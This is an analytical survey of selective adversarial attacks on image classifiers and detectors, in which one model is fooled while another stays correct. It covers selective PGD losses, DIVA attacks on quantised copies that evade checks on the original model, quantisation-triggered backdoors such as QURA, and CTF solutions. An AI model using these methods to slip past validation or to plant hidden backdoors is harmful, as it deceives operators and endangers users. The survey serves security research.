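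Belavadi and colleagues tested this approach on three MNIST classifiers, which judged whether a digit was even, whether it was 5 or more, and whether it was zero. One attack fooled the "5 or more" and "zero" classifiers while protecting the "even" classifier. The "5 or more" classifier's accuracy fell from 88.5 percent to below 20 percent, and the "zero" classifier no longer recognised any zeros. The "even" classifier's accuracy rose slightly.

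For neural networks, the attack protects a classifier by flipping the label used in its loss. It maximises the loss of each attacked classifier on the true label and the loss of each protected classifier on a wrong label. Flipping the label behaves differently during the search from reversing the loss, even though, with two classes, making the wrong label unlikely is the same as making the correct one likely.

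Suppose a reference model has two classes and gives probability p to the correct label, and z is the correct class's score minus the other's. The table shows the derivative of each objective with respect to z, which measures how strongly the objective pushes the reference model towards the correct answer.

| Protective term | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversed cross-entropy** | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
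| **Squared error (Khan and colleagues)** | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.0004 |
| **Log-odds (Renzhi Wang and colleagues)** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Flipped label, cross-entropy (Belavadi and colleagues)** | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

(Renzhi Wang and colleagues use a loss that equals the log-odds against the correct label, if its inputs are the network's raw scores.)

At a gate, the reference only has to be right. The attacker therefore wants a loss term for the reference whose gradient is large while the reference is wrong and almost zero once it is safely right, which leaves the rest of the budget for the target. Reversed cross-entropy behaves this way. The flipped label does the opposite, giving a small gradient when the reference is confidently wrong and a large one when it is already right. With squared error, the gradient is close to zero in both cases, so a reference that has become confidently wrong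 may stay wrong.

The main tests used 993 celebrity photographs and four classifiers built on ResNet-50, one of which the researchers call "Pretty". The table shows each classifier's percentage accuracy after attacks that limited how much each pixel could change.

| Attack | Gender | Glasses | Age | Pretty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 93.8 | 98.7 | 85.7 | 81.8 |
| **PGD on gender** | 0.0 | 50.5 | 40.8 | 35.7 |
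| **Attack gender, protect the rest** | 0.0 | 96.7 | 89.5 | 71.2 |
| **Attack glasses, protect the rest** | 93.8 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 90.6 |
| **Attack gender and pretty, protect the rest** | 1.0 | 54.7 | 99.3 | 38.2 |

Plain PGD on the gender classifier also ruined the accuracy of the other three, although none of them predicts gender. With protection, the attack on gender was just as strong, and the other three kept most of their accuracy. The last row is a failure because the glasses classifier ended close to chance accuracy, while the attack pushed the age classifier far above its original accuracy. A loss that stopped rewarding the age classifier once it was right might have left more of the perturbation for the glasses classifier.

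The attack can make the protected classifier more accurate, because it also corrects some of that classifier's original mistakes. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) calls an image altered to correct a classifier's mistake a hypocritical example. An attacker can therefore start from a photograph that the protected classifier gets wrong, since a single perturbation may both correct that classifier and fool the target.

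Belavadi and colleagues also varied the weights on a second set of faces, attacking the gender classifier and protecting the age classifier. Under the per-pixel cap, a weight of 0.8 on the attack and 0.2 on protection gave an accuracy of 6.1 percent on gender and 52.8 percent on age. Swapping the weights raised accuracy on age to 93.4 percent without weakening the attack, with accuracy on gender at 4.6 percent. Under a Euclidean limit, the same swap weakened the attack, raising accuracy on gender from 34.2 to 60.9 percent.

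The researchers argue that protection becomes impossible when every feature the attack must change also matters to a protected classifier. This claim is too strong for linear classifiers, which can use all the same pixels and still allow a selective perturbation if they weight those pixels differently. Adversarially trained classifiers resisted the attack better, and protection seldom raised their accuracy above its original level.

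### Recoding data for one authorised model

The same idea can protect data. In *Catch-Only-One*, Zihan Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) alter images so that only one authorised model can still classify them. They call these images non-transferable examples. In gate terms, the authorised model is the reference and every other model is a target. The data's owner needs the authorised model's weights but knows nothing about the other models.

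The method depends on the network's first layer, which multiplies the input by a matrix W. The singular value decomposition of W gives a set of perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value. A step of length 1 along one of these directions moves the layer's output a distance equal to that direction's singular value. If the value is zero, the layer's output does not change, and neither does anything later in the network.

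A layer with more inputs than outputs always has many such directions. The first layer of ResNet-50 reduces each patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours from 147 numbers to 64, so at least 83 directions have no effect on the output for a single patch. To recode an image, the owner selects the k directions whose singular values are at most a threshold τ, multiplies each by a random number with standard deviation σ, and adds the sum to the image. This takes about a tenth of a millisecond per image and requires no training.

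Zihan Wang and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits how much the recoded image x̃ can disturb the authorised model's first layer:

‖Wx̃ − Wx‖ < τ·√(kσ² + t)

This holds with probability at least 1 − 2kσ⁴/t², where t is any positive number. The second compares the disturbance with that in another model, whose first layer is W':

‖W'x̃ − W'x‖ − ‖Wx̃ − Wx‖ ≥ c·α·s'·σ − τ·√(kσ² + t)

This holds with probability at least 1 − 2kσ⁴/t² − c·√(2/π). Here, s' is the smallest singular value among the other model's sensitive directions. The misalignment α, between 0 and 1, measures how much those directions overlap with the authorised model's insensitive ones. The owner can choose c between 0 and about 1.25, and a larger c strengthens the guarantee but lowers the minimum probability that it holds.

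When k = 100, σ = 1, t = 50 and c = 0.1, the authorised layer's output moves by less than 12.2τ with probability at least 0.92. With probability at least 0.84, the other layer's output moves by at least 0.1·α·s' − 12.2τ more than the authorised layer's. The second guarantee is useful only if α·s' is more than about 122τ, so the selected directions must have almost no effect on the authorised layer's output.

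Even then, the second bound shows only that the other model's first layer responds more strongly, which does not guarantee a wrong label. The paper extends both bounds through the later layers, but the extension for other models assumes that each later layer preserves a minimum share of the difference. The evidence that other models fail is therefore mainly experimental. The first bound applies exactly only to networks whose patches do not overlap. In ResNet-50 they do, so a perturbation that has no effect on one patch can affect the next.

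The experiments used five networks, among them three transformers (ViT-B, SwinV2-T and DeiT-B) and MambaVision-T, a hybrid design. This table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent:

| Authorised model | Original images | Recoded images | Other four models, recoded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | 80.3 | 80.2 | 0.0–0.1 |
| **ViT-B** | 81.6 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| **SwinV2-T** | 80.9 | 71.7 | 4.3–12.9 |
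| **DeiT-B** | 79.9 | 79.3 | 0.0–1.0 |
| **MambaVision-T** | 82.4 | 81.0 | 0.0–5.8 |

A model with the authorised architecture but different weights did no better, scoring at most 1.2 percent. The method also worked on models that answer questions about images. On a standard test, the authorised model, InternVL3-1B, scored 72.7 percent before recoding and 72.6 percent after, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 78.8 to 18.3 percent.

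These changes are far larger than an ordinary adversarial perturbation. To a person, a strongly recoded photograph looks like coloured noise. Zihan Wang and colleagues intend this, because an image that people could read would contain information that any other model could use too. A small random perturbation along the same directions would probably not fool other models, since they tolerate a little noise. An adversarial example instead uses a small change aimed at the directions to which the target is most sensitive.

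A recoded image would therefore fail a gate that limits the distance from the original. Its "correct" label is the label of the original photograph, and nobody could verify it by looking at the recoded image. An attacker with both models could still use the same principle by running PGD on the target and removing from each step whatever the reference's first layer can detect. The paper does not test this.

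It does test attempts to undo the recoding. A network trained to restore the images barely improved them. Other classifiers stayed at about 10 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, even after retraining on correctly labelled recoded images from CIFAR-10. But the authorised model can classify the recoded images, so they still contain the information needed to do so. Zihan Wang and colleagues accept that someone who estimated the inert directions could filter out part of the perturbation.

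For networks that divide an image into separate patches, the paper describes adding the same random pattern to every patch. An easier attack may be to subtract the image's average patch from each patch. This would cancel the pattern exactly and leave most of the picture, unless the file format had cut off the extreme pixel values. The reported tests do not include this attack. Ordinary compression is also a problem for the legitimate user, since saving recoded CIFAR-10 images as JPEG files at quality 75 reduced the authorised ViT-B's accuracy to 68.4 percent.

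## An original model and its compressed copy

Companies often train one large image classifier and install smaller copies of it on phones and cameras. A copy keeps most of the original's behaviour, but an image can fool the copy without fooling the original. Hao and colleagues designed DIVA, short for "differential evasive attack", to make such images using the weights of both networks, or stand-ins for them.

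### Quantisation and pruning

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. A trained network usually holds each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, but 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so the conversion has to move every weight onto a coarse grid. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, describe the usual mapping, which has a scale S and an offset Z known as the zero point:

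q = clip( round(x / S) + Z, q_min, q_max )

The stored integer q then stands for the value S·(q − Z). With S = 0.02 and Z = 0, a weight of 0.517 becomes 26, which stands for 0.52. Rounding moves a weight inside the grid's range by at most half a step, here 0.01. But a network has millions of weights, and an 8-bit network usually also rounds the results passed between layers. These small errors can change the label of an image that lies near a decision boundary.

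Hao and colleagues used quantisation-aware training, which simulates rounding during training so that the network learns weights that tolerate it. The rounding function is flat between its steps, so its derivative there is zero and doesn't show how to adjust the weights. The training program therefore computes gradients as if the rounding had not happened, a method called the straight-through estimator. An attacker can use the same method to get useful gradients from the compressed copy.

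Hao and colleagues also tested pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, and reduced their networks to about a third of their original size.

### Why an operator might check only the original

One network may need thousands of compressed versions. Hao and colleagues cite Facebook's estimate that its models run on more than 2,000 different chips, in tens of thousands of types of phones and tablets. Some of these devices rarely connect and still run old versions. Hao and colleagues argue that operators usually use only the original for validation and debugging because the versions have similar accuracy.

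Suppose an image makes a camera's compressed model fail, and an engineer runs the image through the original model. If the original gives the correct label, the engineer may conclude that no attack took place. This check works as an informal two-model gate, because an image counts as an attack only if it fools both models. Finding the fault would require running the image through many compressed versions, and perhaps regenerating some of them first.

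### The DIVA objective

DIVA looks for a change to the image that maximises

J = p_original(y) − c·p_copy(y)

where each p is the probability that a network gives to the correct label y, and c is a weight that the attacker chooses. It maximises J with PGD. For the pineapple photograph with c = 1, J rose from 0.015 to at least 0.55.

The gradient of a probability p equals −p times the gradient of its cross-entropy loss. If g_original and g_copy are the two loss gradients, each PGD step therefore follows the sign of

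c·p_copy·g_copy − p_original·g_original

The weights on the two losses change during the attack, whereas most two-model attacks keep them fixed. With c = 1, the weights are nearly equal at the start if both networks are confident. Once the copy's probability is down to 0.1 and the original's is still 0.8, the original's loss has eight times the weight of the copy's, and the remaining steps mostly protect the original. As with a squared-error loss, this protection fades if the original's probability approaches zero.

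A larger c gives more weight to fooling the copy and less to keeping the original correct. Hao and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10. The most selective examples came with c = 10 for ResNet50, 1 for MobileNet and 0.1 for DenseNet121, and they chose 1 as the default because it had the best average. Even c = 0.001 worked fairly well. A likely reason is that a probability very close to 1 barely changes when the image changes slightly. A confident original therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the copy can determine the gradient's direction even when its term has little weight.

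### Three levels of access

In the white-box case, the attacker can compute J directly.

In the semi-black-box case, the attacker has only the copy. Hao and colleagues built a stand-in for the original as follows:

1. Read the copy's weights, scales and zero points, and build a full-precision network with the same architecture.
2. Start this surrogate from publicly available ImageNet weights, or from the copy's own weights.
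3. Train it to reproduce the copy's outputs on 12,811 images, a procedure called distillation.
4. Run DIVA on the surrogate and the copy, then test the images on the real original and the copy.

Distillation normally trains a small network to imitate a large one, but here the compressed copy is the teacher.

In the black-box case, the attacker has neither model's weights. The attacker trains a full-precision surrogate to imitate the compressed copy's outputs, compresses the surrogate, and runs DIVA on the surrogate and its compressed version.

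The surrogates probably had an unrealistic advantage. Hao and colleagues made their originals by fine-tuning public ImageNet networks from TensorFlow's collection, and started the surrogates from the same collection where they could. An attacker would lack this shared starting point if a company had trained its network from scratch. That would hurt a black-box attacker more than one who has the copy's weights, which approximate the original's because compression changes most of them only a little.

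Even very small devices can answer the queries a black-box attacker needs in a practical amount of time. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has temporary access to a microcontroller, feeds it images in place of its sensor input, and sees only the predicted labels. After 50,000 queries, the attacker's surrogates agreed with an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network on about 83 percent of images. The researchers calculated that the queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip.

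### Results on ImageNet

Hao and colleagues tested DIVA on three architectures, using sets of 3,000 photographs that all the relevant networks had classified correctly. The attack had a budget of 8/255 and ran for at most 20 steps. The table gives the range of selective success across the three architectures, in percent.

| Attack | Access to the original | Access to the 8-bit copy | Only the copy fooled |
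|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain PGD on the copy** | Not used | Weights | 30.2–50.9 |
| **DIVA, white-box** | Weights | Weights | 92.3–97 |
| **DIVA, semi-black-box** | Surrogate | Weights | 71.1–96.2 |
| **DIVA, black-box** | Surrogate | Surrogate | 30.3–77.2 |

Trying not to fool the original made the attack only slightly less effective against the copies. White-box DIVA fooled the copies on 95.1 to 97.0 percent of images, which was 1.7 percentage points less than PGD for ResNet50 and DenseNet121 and 3.6 points less for MobileNet. At most about 5 percent of DIVA's images can have fooled both networks.

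On ResNet50, plain PGD's selective success levelled off at 40.8 percent by step 7, while DIVA reached 96.9 percent at step 11. Other ordinary attacks did no better than PGD. Across the three architectures, PGD averaged 40.6 percent, PGD with momentum 39.4 percent and a Carlini-Wagner attack 25.5 percent.

Hao and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the copy's wrong label must not be among the original's five most likely labels. When an attack passes, an engineer would see little sign of the copy's mistake in the original's output. White-box DIVA passed this test 2.6 to 4.2 times as often as PGD. Black-box DIVA passed it on only 17.6 to 21 percent of images, fewer than PGD, so the attack lost much of its stealth when it used surrogates for both networks.

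On pruned networks, with or without quantisation, DIVA succeeded on at least 97.8 percent of images even under the stricter test. Under the ordinary test of selective success, plain PGD came much closer to DIVA than it had on quantised copies, because pruning had changed the networks more. The pruned copies and their originals already disagreed on 17.1 to 33.5 percent of ordinary images, so an attack on the copy was less likely to also fool the original.

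### A face-recognition test and its realism

Hao and colleagues then attacked a face-recognition network trained on photographs of 150 well-known people. The original was 99.4 percent accurate and the 8-bit copy 99.0 percent. White-box DIVA fooled the copy but not the original on about 98 percent of 450 test photographs. In one example, the copy identified the actor Nicolas Cage as the comedian Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7 percent confidence, while the original recognised Cage with 93.4 percent confidence.

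It is harder for an attacker to make the copy misidentify someone as one particular person. In a trial with ten people, a targeted version of DIVA could steer the mistake towards an average of 8.3 of the 150 people.

For this test, the researchers converted the copy to a true 8-bit model with TensorFlow Lite, a program for running networks on small devices. TensorFlow Lite does not provide gradients, so they computed the attack on the training version of the copy and loaded the finished images onto the device. The attack still worked after the conversion. The device was a server board with 62 GiB of memory, though its ARM processor was the type found in phones.

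The study simulates the rest of the scenario. Hao and colleagues did not photograph the altered faces, so the test does not measure the effect of changes in light, angle or focus. They also did not attack a company's product or test its validation process, and they report no case of anyone using such an attack. Their argument that operators may check only the original is based on common practice and the design of popular software.

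They published their code and a guide to reproducing the main results, but no one appears to have replicated them independently. *AERIAL*, a 2026 study of networks that classify brain signals, offers some indirect support for testing simulated copies. It found that simulated 8-bit networks and the same networks running on an edge device agreed on 95 to 98 percent of predictions, for both ordinary and adversarial inputs. Disagreement on the other 2 to 5 percent could still matter for an image close to a boundary.

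### Robust training as a defence

Hao and colleagues also took a publicly available robust ResNet50, made an 8-bit copy and attacked the pair with a budget of 8/255. Plain PGD fooled the copy but not the original on 10.5 percent of images, and DIVA with c = 5 did so on 12.8 percent. The researchers suggest that robust training leaves less space between the boundaries of the two networks.

However, the copy's accuracy was only 22.6 percent under PGD and 21.8 percent under DIVA. If these figures cover the same images as the selective rates, both networks were wrong on about two thirds of them. An operator who checked the original would notice those mistakes, but the device would still have made them.

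The figure of 12.8 percent also understates what DIVA can do, because c = 5 was a poor choice for this pair. With c = 1.5, the best value the researchers found, DIVA fooled the copy 4 percent less often than PGD, but its selective success was 10.1 percent higher. If these are percentage points, about 20.6 percent of the images met both conditions, twice PGD's rate. If the 10.1 percent is a relative gain, the rate would be only 11.6 percent, lower than with c = 5. The test covers one architecture and uses different software from the main experiments, so the size of the drop from 92–97 percent is uncertain.

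Compression can also weaken robustness. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) reports that an adversarially trained network was 74.5 percent accurate under PGD with a budget of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. A version with quantisation built into its training was 68.6 percent accurate, and one quantised after training was 62.9 percent accurate.

These numbers may be unreliable, because a quantised network without adversarial training kept 52.6 percent accuracy under attack in the same experiment, whereas PGD fooled the comparable copies in Hao and colleagues' study almost every time. The attack may have failed to get useful gradients from the quantised network, a problem known as gradient masking.

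Other defences address different parts of the attack. *DivQAT* (2025) changes the quantisation process so that surrogates trained on a network's outputs are worse. This would mainly hinder a black-box attacker, since someone who can read the copy's weights already has a good starting point. *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026) alters the models on edge devices to resist what it calls cross-node attacks. At one setting, its score for resisting attacks was 58.3 percent at full precision and 55.3 percent after 16-bit quantisation. That test used FGSM, PGD and two other attacks, all designed to fool a single model, so it does not show how well the defence would resist DIVA.

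### Do ordinary attacks separate the two models?

Most other work on compression tests whether ordinary adversarial examples made for one network also fool the other, without trying to keep either one correct. *David and Goliath* (2024) reports that the gradients of full-precision networks and their 16-bit or 8-bit copies had a cosine similarity of 0, so they were perpendicular. If so, attacks on one should barely affect the other, and DIVA would be almost unnecessary.

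The measurement may reflect the gradients more than the networks. The output of a truly quantised network changes in steps, so its exact gradient is zero or undefined. *AERIAL* found that simulated 8-bit networks had gradients close to those of the originals, and that attacks transferred largely as before. Pruning half the weights disrupted the gradients and weakened transfer. Hao and colleagues likewise found that PGD images made on an 8-bit copy often fooled the original, which would be surprising if the two networks responded to perpendicular changes.

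Huckelberry and colleagues avoided using the copy's gradients by running PGD on their full-precision surrogate. The resulting images reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3 to 38.0 percent and the full-precision network's from 84.8 to 40.2 percent. Huckelberry and colleagues also cite an earlier test of ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from a network's output scores. ZOO cut the full-precision network's accuracy by 63.6 points but did not reduce the 8-bit network's. Quantisation had prevented ZOO from estimating the gradient, but the 8-bit network was still vulnerable to the surrogate's images.

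After PGD, the 8-bit network misclassified 62.0 percent of the images and the full-precision network misclassified 59.8 percent. From these figures alone, the share of images that fooled only the 8-bit network could be anything from 2.2 to 40.2 percent.

An adversarial patch, which replaces a small visible area of the image, can fool the original model but not its compressed copy, the reverse of what DIVA does. Guesmi and colleagues made patches on 32-bit networks and tested them on 8-bit versions. One type of patch fooled the 32-bit ResNet-56 on 84.4 percent of images and its 8-bit version on 82.4 percent. For VGG-16, the rates were 95.8 and 41.8 percent. If both VGG-16 rates cover the same images, at least 54 percent of those images fooled only the original. An operator who checked one of them on the original would see an error that the device had not made.

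When a model and its compressed copy behave almost identically on ordinary images, finding an image that they label differently may require a search that uses both models. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran two ordinary attacks on compressed MNIST networks. On average, the original and the copy gave different labels to only 18.6 of 10,000 adversarial examples.

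They then built DFLARE, which needs only the two networks' output probabilities. It repeatedly adds noise, blurs the image or changes random pixels, and keeps a change if it widens the difference in confidence or produces a new pattern of outputs. DFLARE found a disagreement for every starting image in 21 pairs of networks, after about 25 queries on average. But it doesn't limit how much an image can change, and it accepts any difference in labels, even if the original network is the one that is wrong. Its 100% success rate therefore doesn't measure how often images would pass a two-model gate.

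Tian and colleagues also used the disagreements to train a small network that predicts the original's label from the copy's output probabilities. In their tests, it repaired up to 48.5 percent of the disagreements without access to the copy's weights. Such a repair could remove some selective examples, though an attacker who knew about it could include the extra network in the attack.

### Planting a difference during compression

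DIVA exploits differences that compression creates by accident. An attacker who can tamper with the model or the compression software can create a difference on purpose by adding a backdoor. A backdoored network behaves normally unless an image contains a trigger, such as a small white square, in which case it gives a label the attacker chose.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, give the typical training loss for a backdoor that becomes active only after quantisation:

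L = CE(f(x), y) + α·CE(f(x_t), y) + β·CE(f_Q(x_t), y_t)

CE is cross-entropy, f is the original model, f_Q is its quantised copy, x_t is the image with the trigger, and y_t is the attacker's label. The first term keeps the original accurate on ordinary images. When the trigger is present, the α term keeps the original correct and the β term makes the copy wrong. The last two terms impose the same label conditions as DIVA, but the attacker changes the network's weights, so one trigger can work on many images.

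*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes a network trained to activate its backdoor only after quantisation. The network was about 83 percent accurate at full precision, and after conversion to 8 bits, the trigger worked more than 90 percent of the time. Such attacks depend on the attacker predicting how the victim will quantise the network. Chen and colleagues note that even a small change in the quantisation method can weaken or disable the backdoor.

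Their own attack, QURA, removes this dependence by tampering with the quantisation software. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.517 would normally round up to 0.52, but malicious software could round it down to 0.50. QURA picks roundings across the network that strengthen its response to a trigger while preserving accuracy on ordinary images. On VGG-16, the trigger worked every time, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percent. An early experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that 4-bit quantisation gives the attacker more freedom than 8-bit, because each rounding choice moves a weight further.

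QURA never alters the full-precision original, so an operator who inspects only that model will not find the backdoor. Scanning the copy may also miss it. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five backdoor defences on networks whose backdoors survived quantisation. One of them, Neural Cleanse, detected the backdoors at full precision, but all five failed on the 8-bit copies, where the trigger still worked more than 99 percent of the time.

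## Security competitions with a two-model gate

Organisers of hacking contests have used the two-model gate as a challenge, and players have published working solutions. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, players look for weaknesses in systems that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. A successful attack reveals a flag, a short piece of text that the player submits for points. Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition*, an introduction for contestants, lists three common types of contest: Jeopardy, attack-defence and mixed. In Jeopardy, teams work through separate challenges, while in attack-defence they attack each other's servers and protect their own.

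Players often publish write-ups of their solutions. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, considers the main point of CTFs to be learning by failing at a challenge, reading someone else's write-up and eventually writing one's own. A write-up of a two-model gate is a useful case report because it often gives the exact rules and the code that beat them. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because players write up what worked and rarely count their failures.

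### Fifty disguised horses

Undergraduates at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign run an annual contest called UIUCTF, as Fawl explains in *UIUCTF 2021*. That year's contest included a challenge called "pwnies_please". Its website showed a picture of a horse, which the player had to alter and upload again. Two ResNet-18 networks then classified the result into one of ten classes, the same ten as in CIFAR-10. The organisers published the site's source code and the weights of a standard network, which they called the "bouncer", but kept a second, robust network hidden. An upload counted as a success if it met three conditions:

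1. The standard network gave any label except "horse".
2. The robust network still gave the label "horse".
3. The image hash differed from that of the original picture by no more than 5.

An image hash is a short fingerprint of a picture, typically 64 bits long, that changes little when the picture changes little. The difference between two hashes is the number of bits that do not match.

Players needed 50 successes within five minutes. That left six seconds for each picture, including the download and upload, so they had to automate the attack.

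The first person to solve the challenge won a $100 prize and, according to *pwnies_please*, had never attacked a machine-learning model before. The solver used FGSM, which needs only one gradient from the published network. In the solver's example, that network classified the altered image of a horse as a dog. The budget was 0.02, which is about 5 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. However, the solver normalised the picture first, which usually means dividing the pixel values by their standard deviation. If the budget applied to the normalised values, the real change was smaller, perhaps one to three levels.

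Another team solved the challenge without computing any gradients. They adapted a method they had used on "Dog or Frog", a challenge from a 2018 contest called picoCTF that had only one model. (The solver that sampritipanda, in *PicoCTF 2018*, published for "Dog or Frog" also compares image hashes, so the closeness rule was not new.) The team gave each candidate image a score, which was the published network's highest score for any other class minus its score for "horse". A positive result meant that the network no longer saw a horse. The search then went as follows:

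1. Change every pixel of the best image so far by a random amount, up to 50 percent in either direction.
2. Discard the new image if its hash differs from the original's by more than 3.
3. Otherwise, keep it if its score is higher than the best so far.
4. Repeat until the score is high enough.

The random search and FGSM both passed the same hash limit, although the random search could change a pixel far more than FGSM did. A hash records an image's coarse pattern, so independent random changes to neighbouring pixels mostly average out. A hash limit is therefore a poor substitute for a perturbation budget, because it allows large changes if they are fine-grained. Researchers have also used gradient attacks to give unrelated images the same hash.

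### Why the hidden model did not matter

Neither solution used the hidden network or a surrogate for it. A player could check the first and third conditions before uploading, since the organisers had published the target and the code for the hash. The only uncertainty was whether the robust network would still classify the image as a horse.

The reference model would usually still classify the image correctly, because the FGSM step followed the standard network's gradient, and standard and robust classifiers tend to be sensitive to almost unrelated changes. The organisers had also chosen a reference trained to resist small changes.

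The random search kept whichever changes hurt the published network's performance, so it did not select for changes that also hurt the robust network's. Very large changes could still have made the horse unrecognizable to both networks. The team set its hash limit at 3 instead of 5 partly because it expected images that differed radically from the original to fail the robust check more often.

The organisers could have made the gate harder by swapping the two networks, so that the robust one was the target and the standard one the reference. The player would then have needed a larger perturbation to fool the target, and Awad and colleagues found that images made to fool a robust network often fool standard ones too.

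### How many failures the gate forgave

The two solutions describe the failure rule differently. According to *pwnies_please*, more than three consecutive failures reset the count of successes to zero. The other team describes a counter that rose with every failure, and concludes that a player could make at most three errors before reaching 50 successes. An attack would need to be much more reliable under the second version of the rule.

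Suppose each upload passes with probability p, independently of the others. If the player can fail at most three times in total, the chance of reaching 50 successes is

P = p⁵⁰ · Σ C(49 + k, k) · (1 − p)ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

Here k is the number of failures, and C(49 + k, k) counts the ways to place them among the 49 + k uploads before the last one, which is always a success in a winning run. With p = 0.9, the factor p⁵⁰ is 0.00515 and the sum is 40.85, so their product is about 21 percent.

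If only four failures in a row cause a reset, the player has to reach each new success before four consecutive failures, and must do so 50 times:

P = (1 − (1 − p)⁴)⁵⁰

The table gives both results in percent.

| Uploads that pass | At most three failures in total | Never four failures in a row |
|---|---|---|
| **70** | 0.001 | 67 |
| **80** | 0.3 | 92 |
| **90** | 21 | 99.5 |
| **95** | 73 | 99.97 |
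| **99** | 99.8 | over 99.99 |

If the limit was three failures in total, a player whose attack worked on 90 percent of pictures would need almost five runs on average, all within the time limit. If only consecutive failures counted, the same player would almost certainly succeed on the first run, and even an attack that worked on 70 percent of pictures would usually win. So the flag is strong evidence of a reliable attack only if the limit applied to total failures. The FGSM solver expected the success rate to be "quite reliable" but gave no number.

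The hidden network's mistakes on unaltered pictures also limit the pass rate. If it failed to recognise one unaltered horse in ten, an attack that ignored this network would rarely pass on much more than 90 percent of pictures, unless the organisers had removed those horses beforehand. The assumption that attempts are independent could also fail. If the site showed the same picture again after a failure, one difficult horse could cause four failures in a row, making the more lenient rule stricter than the table suggests.

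### Two detectors that must disagree

"Attack CNN?", a challenge in No Hack No CTF 2025, required two models to disagree but did not specify which one had to be right. ICEDTEA, a cybersecurity team from Taiwan, organised the contest in July 2025, and CTFtime, a website that tracks such contests, lists 473 teams for it. The challenge used two object detectors, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10, trained to find traffic signs and traffic lights. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score, whereas a classifier gives the whole picture one label.

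The organisers supplied both detectors, so players had white-box access to the whole gate. The website reduced each detector's output to one class and one confidence, and revealed the flag if

class_v8 ≠ class_v10

|confidence_v8 − confidence_v10| ≥ 0.4

One passing image was enough. azadin, in *NHNC 2025 CTF*, first looked for a sign on which the detectors were likely to differ. The challenge files included a confusion matrix for each detector, a table of how often it gives each label to objects of each true class. azadin compared the accuracy on four classes, given here in percent:

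| Class | YOLOv8 | YOLOv10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| **Green Light** | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| **Speed Limit 50** | 92 | 83 | 9 |
| **Speed Limit 90** | 79 | 68 | 11 |

azadin chose a picture of a Speed Limit 90 sign. If both matrices cover the same test images, simple counting shows that YOLOv8 was right and YOLOv10 wrong on between 11 and 32 percent of these signs, compared with about 1 percent of stop signs. These figures are not pass rates. Many of YOLOv10's errors were signs it missed completely, which may not count as naming a different class, and the gate also requires a gap in confidence.

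azadin then wrote a script that distorted the picture at random, up to 1,000 times. Each attempt started from the original and rotated it by up to 25 degrees, blurred it, and multiplied its colour, contrast and brightness by separate factors between 0.4 and 1.6. Finally, it added random noise with a standard deviation of 25 levels. The script ran both detectors on each result and stopped at the first one that met the gate's conditions. azadin's write-up includes the output for three of the attempts:

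| Attempt | YOLOv8 | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Speed Limit 90 (0.94) | Speed Limit 90 (0.78) |
| **2** | Speed Limit 80 (0.33) | Nothing found |
| **17** | Speed Limit 90 (0.86) | Speed Limit 60 (0.34) |

On the 17th attempt, the two models' confidences differed by 0.52, and uploading that image produced the flag. The script tested the same JPEG file it later uploaded, so rounding and compression could not undo the result.

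The search succeeded quickly, but this does not show that choosing the sign by class accuracy helped, because azadin reports only one run on one photograph. Testing the method would mean running the same script on many pictures of each sign and comparing how many attempts each sign needed. The confusion matrices describe errors on ordinary images, and a detector that recognises almost every clear stop sign might still fail on a rotated, blurred one.

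The server also gave YOLOv8's label as "Stop", whereas the local result was "Speed Limit 90". YOLOv10's label and both confidences, 0.86 and 0.34, were unchanged, so the server had probably found the same boxes but used a different list of class names for YOLOv8. If so, the gate was easier than it looked, because the detectors could recognise the same sign and still appear to name different classes. azadin's first attempt might then have failed only because its confidences were 0.16 apart.

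### A gradient that came from neither model

Another player solved the same challenge with what *attack CNN?* describes as PGD. But this player's code computes the gradient of the image's mean brightness, not of a model's loss:

mean(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Raising any pixel value raises the mean by the same amount, so the gradient is 1/N everywhere, where N is the number of pixel values (640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800). PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which is always positive here, so every step brightens the whole image evenly, regardless of its content or the detectors' outputs.

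The settings allow an exact account of the result. The code first adds a random number u between −0.03 and 0.03 to each pixel value. It then takes 40 steps of 0.005, but does not let any value move more than 0.03 from this random start. The picture reaches that limit after six steps, and the other 34 change nothing. Apart from values near black or white, each one ends at

x' = x + u + 0.03

The total change is between 0 and 0.06, or about 0 to 15 levels out of 255. That can be twice the stated budget of 0.03, because the code measures the budget from the random start, not the original picture. The code makes up to 20 attempts, which differ only in u. In effect, the attack adds random noise to a slightly brighter picture and checks whether the result passes.

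The player named the function "pgd_with_dummy_grad", so they seem to have known that the gradient was a placeholder. The code also turns off gradient calculation whenever it runs a detector. A real PGD attack on this gate could, for example, have followed the gradient of YOLOv8's confidence minus YOLOv10's until the image met both conditions.

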